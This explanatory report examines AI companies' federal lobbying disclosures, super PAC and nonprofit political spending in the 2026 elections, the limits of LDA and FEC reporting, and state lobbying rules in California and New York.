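The table shows the lobbying expenses each company reported for itself, in millions of dollars. A dash means the table has no figure, not that the company spent nothing.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | just under 1.8 | 0.72 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 8.0 | – | – | 0.65 |
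| Apr–Jun 2025 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 3.2 | – | 0.79 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | – | 1.01 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.46 | – | – | – | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 7.1 | 2.9 | about 2.3 | – |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 1.2 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | – |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | – | – | – | 5.9 | – | – | – |

Most of Anthropic's figures come from Legilist, a website that republishes lobbying records. OpenAI's total for 2024 comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, and many of the other figures come from the news site Axios, which tallies the reports each quarter. The Albanian-language news site 24 Orë reported in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent nearly $6 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, and that each set a record.

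Lobbying spending grew fastest at the two specialist AI developers. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double its total for the same months a year earlier. Meta's spending has not grown, but it still spends more than both combined. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta's $5.9 million in the third quarter was the most of any big technology company.

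Part of the growth comes from the industry facing more political fights and building a more permanent presence in Washington, according to lobbyists and political experts whose comments to the Financial Times Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises. A permanent office costs much the same every quarter, whether or not Congress is close to passing anything, so rising totals are a poor measure of how hard a company is fighting a particular bill.

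Some spending increases coincide with a policy dispute. Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when it was at odds with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) found that the company's report listed the dispute among its topics.

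### Why published totals disagree

Press reports give different lobbying figures for the same company and quarter, partly because a company can file under several names. Alphabet reports through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube, as Munis (2026) explained in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*. In the first quarter of 2026, Google alone spent $2.9 million, while Alphabet as a whole spent $4.13 million. In the second quarter, the figures were $3.57 million and $5.3 million.

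OpenAI also filed two reports for the second quarter of 2025. Its for-profit company reported spending $620,000 on lobbying, on subjects including AI and copyright, and the nonprofit that controlled the company reported another $150,000, on AI research and development. The figure usually cited is $620,000, but the organisation spent $770,000 in total, about 24% more. To find both amounts, a reader has to know that the company registers as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and that the nonprofit files separately.

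Totals can also count outside firms' fees twice. POGO's total of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 was 23% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the three companies' own second-quarter reports add up to only $4.4 million. POGO probably added the fees that hired lobbying firms reported separately. BGR Government Affairs, for example, files its own reports with Nvidia as its client. If so, POGO counted those fees twice, since each company's own total already includes them. The $6 million in 24 Orë fits this explanation. Spending did rise, by closer to 30% on the companies' own figures.

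Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported the largest figure in circulation, almost $130 million received by Washington lobbyists in 2025 for work related to AI. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million of this in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. The annual figure counts what lobbyists received for AI work, whoever paid them, so adding it to the company totals would count the companies' fees to outside firms twice.

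The $130 million also does not measure what AI developers spent, because lobbying fees count as "related to AI" even when they come from other organisations, some of which want to restrict the developers. The Motion Picture Association spent $690,000 in the second quarter of 2025 on subjects that included AI, and the Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.9 million. Both lobbied on the NO FAKES Act, which would make people liable for unauthorised digital replicas of performers.

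The figure also depends on how an analyst treats a report that lists AI alongside tax and trade. Filers give only one total, so the analyst must either count all of it or estimate AI's share. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (January 2026) used a smaller number, apparently because it sorted the money by who paid rather than by subject. Neither number is wrong, but quoting both as "AI industry lobbying" confuses spending by particular companies with spending on a particular subject.

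### One report, line by line

Anthropic filed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 on the evening of 20 July, the deadline. Anthony Cimino, one of the lobbyists listed in it, signed the report. It is more detailed than most such reports, so it gives a fair idea of how much the form can reveal when filled in carefully.

Anthropic reported a total of $1.97 million on line 13. Line 14 shows which definition of lobbying the company used to calculate that total, either the LDA's or one from tax law.

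The rest of the report is organised by issue. The filer chooses codes from a fixed list on line 15, such as "DEF" for defence. The filer completes a separate page for each code, describing the specific issues on line 16, listing the parts of government contacted on line 17 and naming the lobbyists on line 18. Anthropic used seven codes.

| Issue code | Entries on line 16 | Contacted | Lobbyists named |
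|---|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | 25 | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury | 7 |
| Science and technology | The same 25 | The same five | 7 |
| Defence | 18 | The same five | 7 |
| Labour | 4 | House, Senate, White House Office | 5 |
| Consumer safety | 2 | House, Senate | 2 |
| Health | 1 | House, Senate | 3 |
| Energy | 1 | House, Senate | 3 |

The 25 entries under the computer industry code include everything listed under the other codes. Nine are broad topics, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". One is a Commerce Department rule on exports of AI chips. Twelve are numbered bills, on subjects from chip exports to children's safety online and the military use of AI. The other three are the annual defence bill, the federal budget and a proposal called the AI National Security Safeguards Act.

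The bill numbers are the most useful part of Anthropic's report because a reader can use them to look up each text and see what was at stake for the company. A bill number alone is not enough, so Anthropic attached a phrase to each one, but these descriptions add very little. For example, the phrase for the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026 is "matters related to Artificial Intelligence".

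Line 17 becomes interesting when set beside Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter. That earlier report listed only the House, the Senate and the White House Office. By June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which led to its models "going dark" and set off a scramble to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Commerce and the Treasury then appeared in the second-quarter report. A careful reader could notice the change, but would have to learn the reason from the news, because "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation" appears in both reports in the same words. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.)

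Neither report lists the Defense Department among the agencies contacted, although both list defense procurement and the department's dispute with Anthropic over acceptable use as issues. A reader cannot tell whether the company discussed the dispute only with Congress and the White House, talked to Pentagon officials whom the LDA does not cover, or talked to the Pentagon in ways that fall under an exception, such as discussing a case already in court.

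The seven people on line 18 are Mary Croghan, Leah Graham, Jared Powell, Anthony Cimino, Benjamin Merkel, Justin Maturo and Brian Peters. The column for their previous government jobs is empty, but the earlier first-quarter report lists such jobs for Merkel and Maturo. Merkel was a special assistant to the President and liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Maturo worked at the Defense Department and then, until January 2026, as a House member's deputy chief of staff.

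Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is not on the list, and neither is any other person known mainly as an executive of the company.

### What the form leaves out

Anthropic's report lists twelve bill numbers but doesn't indicate whether the company supported or opposed any of them. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic has publicly argued for strict controls, but a reader couldn't tell from the reports whether the two companies were on the same side.

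The companies also disagree about issues other than exports. Munis reported that in Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would exempt developers of the most advanced models from liability for some disasters, including ones that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. Anthropic backed a different bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. If Congress considered the same two bills, the two companies' federal reports might contain identical entries.

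A bill number in a lobbying report also does not show whether the company tried to change the bill's text. Both Meta and Google have reported lobbying on children's online safety. Issue One, which campaigns against the technology companies on this subject, says that Meta tried to insert language into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry legal immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Even an honest and complete LD-2 would not show whether this is true.

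The reports list the institutions lobbied but not the individual officials. "U.S. Senate" covers a hundred senators and thousands of staff, so Anthropic's seven lobbyists may have met the sponsor of every bill on the list or spent three months with two committees. "White House Office" is a little more precise, but it could still mean a junior aide or the President.

Nobody can divide the $1.97 million among the seven issue codes. An equal split would be meaningless, because Anthropic entered the same text under two of the codes and probably spent far more on defence and exports than on health care, to which it gave one line.

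Knowing what share of a company's lobbying concerned AI hardly matters for Anthropic, whose whole business is AI, but it matters a great deal for the bigger companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency. Microsoft's report for the previous quarter covered tax, digital trade and software patents. Meta spent three times as much as Anthropic on federal lobbying in the second quarter, but it might have spent less than Anthropic on AI policy.

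Many reports are much less detailed than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists a total of $890,000, three issue codes and four lobbyists, but no bill. Its longest description of the issues is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy". The LDA asks filers to list bill numbers as far as practicable, so either OpenAI's lobbyists discussed no particular bill that quarter or the report is less specific than the law intends.

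OpenAI can be more specific. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from an earlier engagement, including the CREATE AI Act of 2023, sponsored by Senator Martin Heinrich. Tony Samp, one of the lobbyists on that engagement, had been Heinrich's senior policy adviser. The filings list both Samp's former job and Heinrich's bill, and a reader can learn more from those two facts together than from everything OpenAI reported for the end of 2025.

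OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, discussed an even more explicit memo at the White House in March 2025. According to the Revolving Door Project, which cites Axios, the memo called on the government to override state AI laws, let AI models learn from copyrighted material, invest in infrastructure and write "balanced" export rules. The public knows those positions because a journalist reported them. The LDA did not require OpenAI to publish the memo or anything like it, and Lehane is not among the four lobbyists listed in the later report.

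### Nvidia and export controls

Nvidia is a good test of the disclosure form because one policy matters so much to the company. The federal government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive whose resignation Nvidia has since announced, argued the company's case in person.

Nvidia reported a modest $4.9 million in lobbying spending for 2025, less than Meta spent in most single quarters. Changes in its spending also did not match the government's decisions on chip exports. In the first three months of 2025 Nvidia spent $940,000, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025) linked to its push for friendlier export rules. In April the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Spending then fell to $620,000. In July the company announced that the government would let it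 resume H20 sales, and Axios remarked that Nvidia was "securing major wins in Washington" while spending less than other technology giants. Its quarterly spending tripled to $1.9 million only after that.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met President Trump and, separately, a group of Republican senators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* Some senators called the discussion productive, but John Kennedy remained sceptical about selling advanced chips to China. Democrats, who were excluded from the closed-door meeting, wanted Huang to testify in public. Five days after the meetings, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

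An outsider can establish that the meetings happened and that the decision followed, but not that Huang changed the President's mind. The government's 25% share gave it a reason of its own to agree, and Trump may have nearly decided before Huang arrived. Nvidia also had to overcome opposition from officials and members of Congress who regarded the sales as a security risk, and its ordinary lobbyists had presumably been talking to some of them for months.

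The lobbying report for that quarter adds little even to this. Nvidia reported $1.46 million, and the description, as reproduced by the filing tracker Quiver Quantitative, lists semiconductor trade policy, the Chip Security Act, the annual defence bill, and export controls. It shows that Nvidia was lobbying on exports, which was already clear. The total should include the cost of Huang's meetings to the extent that they counted as lobbying, but the form has no place to list the meetings or to name an executive below the 20% threshold.

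Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million in lobbying expenses for January to March 2026. It listed five lobbyists and contacts with Commerce, the Treasury, the National Security Council and other White House offices. Four of the five lobbyists had worked in government. One of them, Zachary Isakowitz, had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee responsible for export controls. Under its trade code, Nvidia listed three bills and the annual defence bill. Under each of the other four codes, it stated that there was no specific legislation, whereas OpenAI's report leaves this unclear.

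Nvidia also used the tax-law definition of lobbying (Method C), which counts contacts with fewer executive branch officials. This is an odd fit for the company, because the executive branch handles its main concern, and Nvidia's reported total may leave out some of its efforts to persuade officials below cabinet level.

Some investors have asked for more disclosure than the law requires. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026) lists a filed shareholder resolution requesting that Nvidia publish an annual report on its lobbying payments.

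### Executives inside the White House

In 2026 the administration appointed Huang to the White House's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, together with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. Issue One argues that the appointments gave them direct influence over federal policy. The appointments did give them regular opportunities to influence it, although officials do not always follow their advisers' recommendations.

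The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) handles federal advisory committees badly. It exempts what people say as members of a committee, which makes sense when the committee's meetings and papers are public, because they provide another record. But a chief executive who joins a committee also gets to know the officials who run it and can talk to them outside the meetings. Those conversations could be lobbying contacts, but they would not be reported under the executive's name unless he spent enough of his time lobbying to meet the LDA's test.

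Access can also help executives avoid testifying. Issue One reports that the White House stepped in to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. If someone asked for this help, the request may not count as lobbying, because it need not concern any bill, regulation or contract.

### What analyses of the filings have found

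Most published research on AI lobbying starts from these reports, and watchdog groups and reporters have done much of it. They usually add up the spending of a chosen list of companies and compare it with an earlier period. Issue One found that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. That increase is much smaller than the AI specialists' because Meta and the other established companies account for most of the money.

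Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first. Alphabet had 111 and Meta 86. The count includes people at outside firms, 31 of whom worked for two or more of the six companies. A senator's aide may not know which client a shared lobbyist is speaking for, and the clients may disagree.

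The analysts' interpretations are less reliable than their totals. POGO's article on the third quarter quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but some of the companies favour more oversight. The reports can't settle this because they don't distinguish money spent supporting a safety bill from money spent opposing it. The totals show that the companies take Washington more seriously than they did, but not what they want from it.

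The Campaign Legal Center's case study examines the AI industry's political spending and the policies that followed, and compares AI companies with the cryptocurrency, oil and drug industries. It argues that the AI industry concentrated on the incoming Trump administration from late 2024, obtained clear "returns" in influence over policy, and then turned to Congress. The sequence is plausible, and the comparison with cryptocurrency is useful because that industry had recently used the same combination of lobbying and election money. But the administration had its own reasons to favour AI companies, and a single case cannot separate their effect from that of the spending.

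A stronger test would compare what each company asked for with what it got, over many bills and decisions, to see whether companies that spent more, or whose executives had more meetings, won more often. For the years before 1995, researchers would at least know which side each registered lobbyist was on, because the 1946 Act's form included that question. For AI, they have to reconstruct companies' positions from press statements, public comments and leaks. These sources are least likely to exist for issues on which a company would rather not be quoted.

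## AI industry money in elections, advertising and allied groups

Lobbying reports cover what companies spend to influence officials, but not what companies, executives and investors spend to help elect those officials or change voters' minds. In the 2026 midterm campaign, two networks of political groups with opposing goals handled much of the AI industry's spending of this kind.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its money came from very few people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds largely from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Leading the Future passes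 money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs ads about policy.

Public First formed some months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which may campaign on policy and generally need not name its donors. The nonprofit funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which works with both parties. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

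Both networks have donors with a commercial interest in the outcome. Leading the Future's backers hold stakes in companies that state AI laws would regulate. When it announced its first gift, Anthropic (2026) called for chip export controls and for transparency rules that would apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics think Anthropic's policies would benefit its business. Anthropic replies that good governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Both could be right, since a rule that costs Anthropic money can cost its less prepared competitors more.

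Meta has acted mostly on its own, through committees aimed at state elections, such as the American Technology Excellence Project, which it set up in 2025. *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal, lists Meta among the companies tied to groups that want to influence state legislatures as well as Congress. State campaign finance rules cover much of that spending, so federal totals don't include it.

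### Announced money and recorded money

Published totals for Leading the Future differ by tens of millions of dollars. In April 2026 the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center has cited a total of $125 million. The FEC records in White's tracker show about $75.8 million from outside donors, nearly all of it from four people.

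Some of the difference may be pledges that donors never paid, and some may be money that went straight to Build American AI, whose donors do not appear in FEC records. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explains. Totals that combine several groups have the same problem. For example, Issue One wrote in April that technology leaders had put more than $190 million into their super PACs, and it linked to the Axios article that reported Leading the Future's announcement.

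AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future's committees accounted for $37.6 million of that and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. That leaves about $18 million of its recorded receipts for other expenses, including staff, consultants and the money it passed to Build American AI.

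Public First Action's income is much harder to check. On 30 June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If both statements are right, other donors had given over $60 million, but no public record names them or confirms the sum. They might be philanthropists with no stake in the industry, or people who own shares in Anthropic. White's tracker describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, which does not fit the nonprofit's own figures.

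### What each kind of group must report

| Who pays for the message | What federal rules make public | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Donors above $200, transfers, direct payees, and advertising for or against each candidate | Firms that a payee hires in turn |
| 501(c)(4) that gives to a super PAC | The super PAC names the nonprofit as its donor | In most cases, the nonprofit's own donors |
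| 501(c)(4) that advertises about policy | An annual tax return with total income and grants, long afterwards | Donors, and what each campaign cost |
| Company that advertises its own views | Little beyond the sponsor's name on broadcast advertisements | The cost, unless it is part of an LDA total that uses the tax definition |

A super PAC's report also gives each donor's employer, so anyone can see that Brockman works for OpenAI.

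Policy advertising has the weakest rules. Suppose Build American AI pays for a video that tells viewers state AI laws will cost jobs and asks them to call their senator. Campaign finance law generally does not apply, because the video does not mention an election or support a candidate. The LDA does not apply either, because it does not cover appeals to the public. If the video runs on television, the station must keep a public file that names the group and records what it paid for the airtime, but no federal law requires a social network to keep such a file.

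Build American AI's founders planned to spend heavily on this kind of advertising. At the launch, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would promote the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states, while Leading the Future concentrated on elections.

### One primary, traced from both sides

The June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district drew more of the two networks' money than any other primary. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's bill to regulate AI developers, and Public First backed him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million from the two networks in this race, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan's total is slightly higher, with $8.1 million spent against Bores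 and about $15 million for him.

FEC records allow a reader to follow the money spent against Bores through four steps.

1. On 12 September 2025, Greg and Anna Brockman each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. The committee named them in its report for the second half of the year, which NOTUS covered when it came out. The deadline for that report was 31 January 2026.
2. Leading the Future sent Think Big $5 million on 15 December and another $5 million on 24 February, as Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows. It sent $10 million more between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).
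3. Think Big spent $8.2 million on opposing Bores and reported the amounts and the target.
4. Think Big sent more than 90% of its money to a recently registered Delaware company, according to a complaint to the FEC. **The trail of payments stops here.** The reports do not show who made the advertisements, who placed them or what each firm earned.

Even the first three steps cannot link a specific advertisement to a specific donor, because the Brockmans' money went into the same account as Andreessen's and Horowitz's. The Brockmans supplied about a third of the network's money, so their proportional share of the spending against Bores would be about $2.7 million.

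In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission had together paid over $10 million that year to two corporations. Both had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked for comment.

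Political committees often pay a consultant who hires others, and they usually need to report only the consultant. The complaint therefore depends on whether the Delaware companies did any real work. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that companies so new and unpublicised could not plausibly have supplied everything attributed to them. If they merely passed the money on, the committees had to name the real suppliers. The companies' shared registration date and mail-centre addresses make it reasonable to suspect that they did, but don't prove it.

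The money spent in support of Bores is hidden at the other end. It almost certainly went through Jobs and Democracy, Public First's committee for Democratic races. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that this committee had received $15.4 million from Public First Action and $4 million from the Public First super PAC. The super PAC has to name its donors, and Amodei is one of them. **For the $15.4 million, the trail stops at the nonprofit.**

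Voters could find out who paid to defeat Bores, but not which firms they hired. Voters could not find out who provided about four-fifths of the money that Public First's groups gave to the committee supporting him. They could also see spending before its source, because super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but report donations monthly or quarterly. In July, White's tracker showed that Public First's committees had spent $20.8 million, but they had so far reported only $9.2 million in receipts.

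Anthropic has tried to keep its own money out of election campaigns. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its super PACs in the records that Koltai examined. It says other donors gave it at least $60 million, which would cover that amount, so it may have kept to the condition. But when one donor pays for a nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on elections. The public also cannot check whether Public First Action kept to the condition, because its accounts are private.

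Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described Public First Action as a lobbying organisation. If the group does lobby Congress and registers under the LDA, it would have to name Anthropic as a backer only if the company took an active part in planning or directing the lobbying.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

In an analysis for Bellingcat, an investigative news organisation, Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an advertisement telling voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. It funded another telling voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did the same in Texas, advertising for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four advertisements mentioned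 AI.

FEC records list the donor behind an advertisement but not the policy the donor wants. A voter in Utah who looked up Think Big would find Leading the Future, then Andreessen and Brockman, and would have to work out their policy aims from the news. LD-2 reports similarly list bills without the filer's position. The candidates McAdams and Gober presumably knew who was paying to help them and what those people thought about state AI laws, so the spending could affect policy even if no voter connected it with AI.

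### Backers who became known late

In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said the campaign used undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram and courted "left-of-center" influencers.

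The title of Tech Oversight Project's press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), names OpenAI and Palantir as funders, which goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given neither of them money. Palantir, a data analysis company, also denied contributing, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter's feed*. FEC records are consistent with both denials, because they show gifts from Brockman as an individual and from Lonsdale Enterprises, a Palantir co-founder's firm.

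Brockman's money may still have helped pay the influencers. NOTUS reported that the super PAC Leading the Future had given money to the nonprofit Build American AI, and Brockman and his wife had supplied half of what Leading the Future had raised by then. Any other donors to Build American AI remain unknown.

The evidence is weaker for a website that the blog article *The Influence Machine* calls a "synthetic newsroom". More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy, and it targeted advocacy organisations. A researcher named Johnston, whom OpenAI later subpoenaed, traced it to political consulting firms connected to Leading the Future's network. Consultants often work for several clients, so this link does not show who commissioned the site.

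### Results after the vote

Leading the Future's committees spent about $5 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, more than they spent on any other general election race. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Public First suffered a costlier defeat in June, when Bores finished second after the network had spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future could count his loss as a victory, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, The Intercept reported.

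After the November vote, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was also mixed. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so party probably mattered more to their results than which AI network had paid for the advertisements.

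Public anger about the data centres that AI requires seems to have hurt the industry more than its opponents' money did. Voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that the issue had helped Democratic candidates.

The groups' win rates are a poor measure of how much their spending affected results. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by spending small sums on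 candidates who would have won anyway, and those candidates may still be grateful.

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million on attacks in the whole campaign, and White's tracker shows nearly all of it going against one candidate, who had written an AI law. The network may have cared more about discouraging other legislators from proposing similar laws than about who represented one New York district. Election results would not show that effect, because it would consist of bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

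### What the companies disclose by choice

OpenAI has distanced itself from Brockman's gift and says that he acted in a personal capacity, but its employees were not satisfied. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages that show the dispute. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*) and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

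The best evidence that disclosure can restrain AI money is that OpenAI's staff could press Brockman because they knew what he had given. He had also defended his political giving in a public post in late 2025, but the law required the FEC filing to name him whether he posted or not. Nobody can put the same pressure on Public First Action's other donors without knowing who they are.

Anthropic announced both of its gifts to Public First Action, including the amounts and conditions, although no law required it to. Most donors to such groups disclose less. But Anthropic did not promise in either announcement to publish its future gifts, and OpenAI's denial covers only two named groups. A company policy of publishing every payment to super PACs, nonprofits and trade associations would reveal much more than these statements, and more than the lobbying report that investors want from Nvidia.

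### Letters written by AI

Companies have also paid for messages that officials believed came from the public. The largest documented case, in a 2017 federal proceeding on internet regulation, did not use generative AI. Four years later, New York's Attorney General reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the proceeding's 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent.

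Experiments have shown that AI can write such messages convincingly. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance. He submitted them through a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal, and later withdrew them. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

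The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner then sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote the others. The response rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. Companies today can use far better models than those used in either experiment.

The LDA defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays. An AI model is neither an individual nor paid, so only a person behind the message can count as the lobbyist. Suppose a policy manager at an AI developer tells an AI agent to write to all 535 members of Congress every week about a safety bill, in the company's name and with different arguments for each member. The agent sends 6,955 letters in a 13-week quarter. The manager spends two hours a week supervising it, or about 5% of her working time.

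Each letter is a lobbying contact. If the letters count as hers, she has made nearly 7,000 contacts but is still not a lobbyist, because she falls far below the 20% threshold for time spent lobbying. Time was a reasonable measure when people had to write the letters themselves. A company with no other lobbyists would not have to register. A company that had already registered would add the cost of her time and the computing to its total, but that might be too little to change a figure rounded to the nearest $10,000.

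If the agent instead drafts letters for voters to sign, the work becomes grassroots lobbying, which the LDA does not cover. The Supreme Court's 1954 remark about an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" suggests that the 1946 Act might have covered it, but not if the company paid for it out of its own revenue.

An advocacy group might also use a commercial chatbot to write its letters. The group would be paying the developer for a subscription, not to influence anyone. The developer would be no more a lobbyist than the telegraph office in Warren, Pennsylvania, was when it sent the utility company's 1,300 messages in 1935.

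## State registers and AI bills in California and New York

California and New York have passed AI safety laws, while Congress has not. Unlike the LDA, both states' lobbying laws cover appeals to the public. The fights over three bills in those states left a fuller record of lobbying than a federal fight would have.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the two California bills. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits, according to a California Assembly committee's summary. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed the less demanding SB 53 a year later. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report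 critical incidents.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill went further than California's SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it.

### What the two states require

Under California's Political Reform Act, which voters passed by ballot initiative in 1974, a hired lobbyist must register after earning $2,000 in a month for communicating with state officials. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she spends a third of her paid time in a month communicating with them directly. This threshold is harder to meet than the federal 20% test, which also counts preparation time. An organisation with no lobbyists must still report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions.

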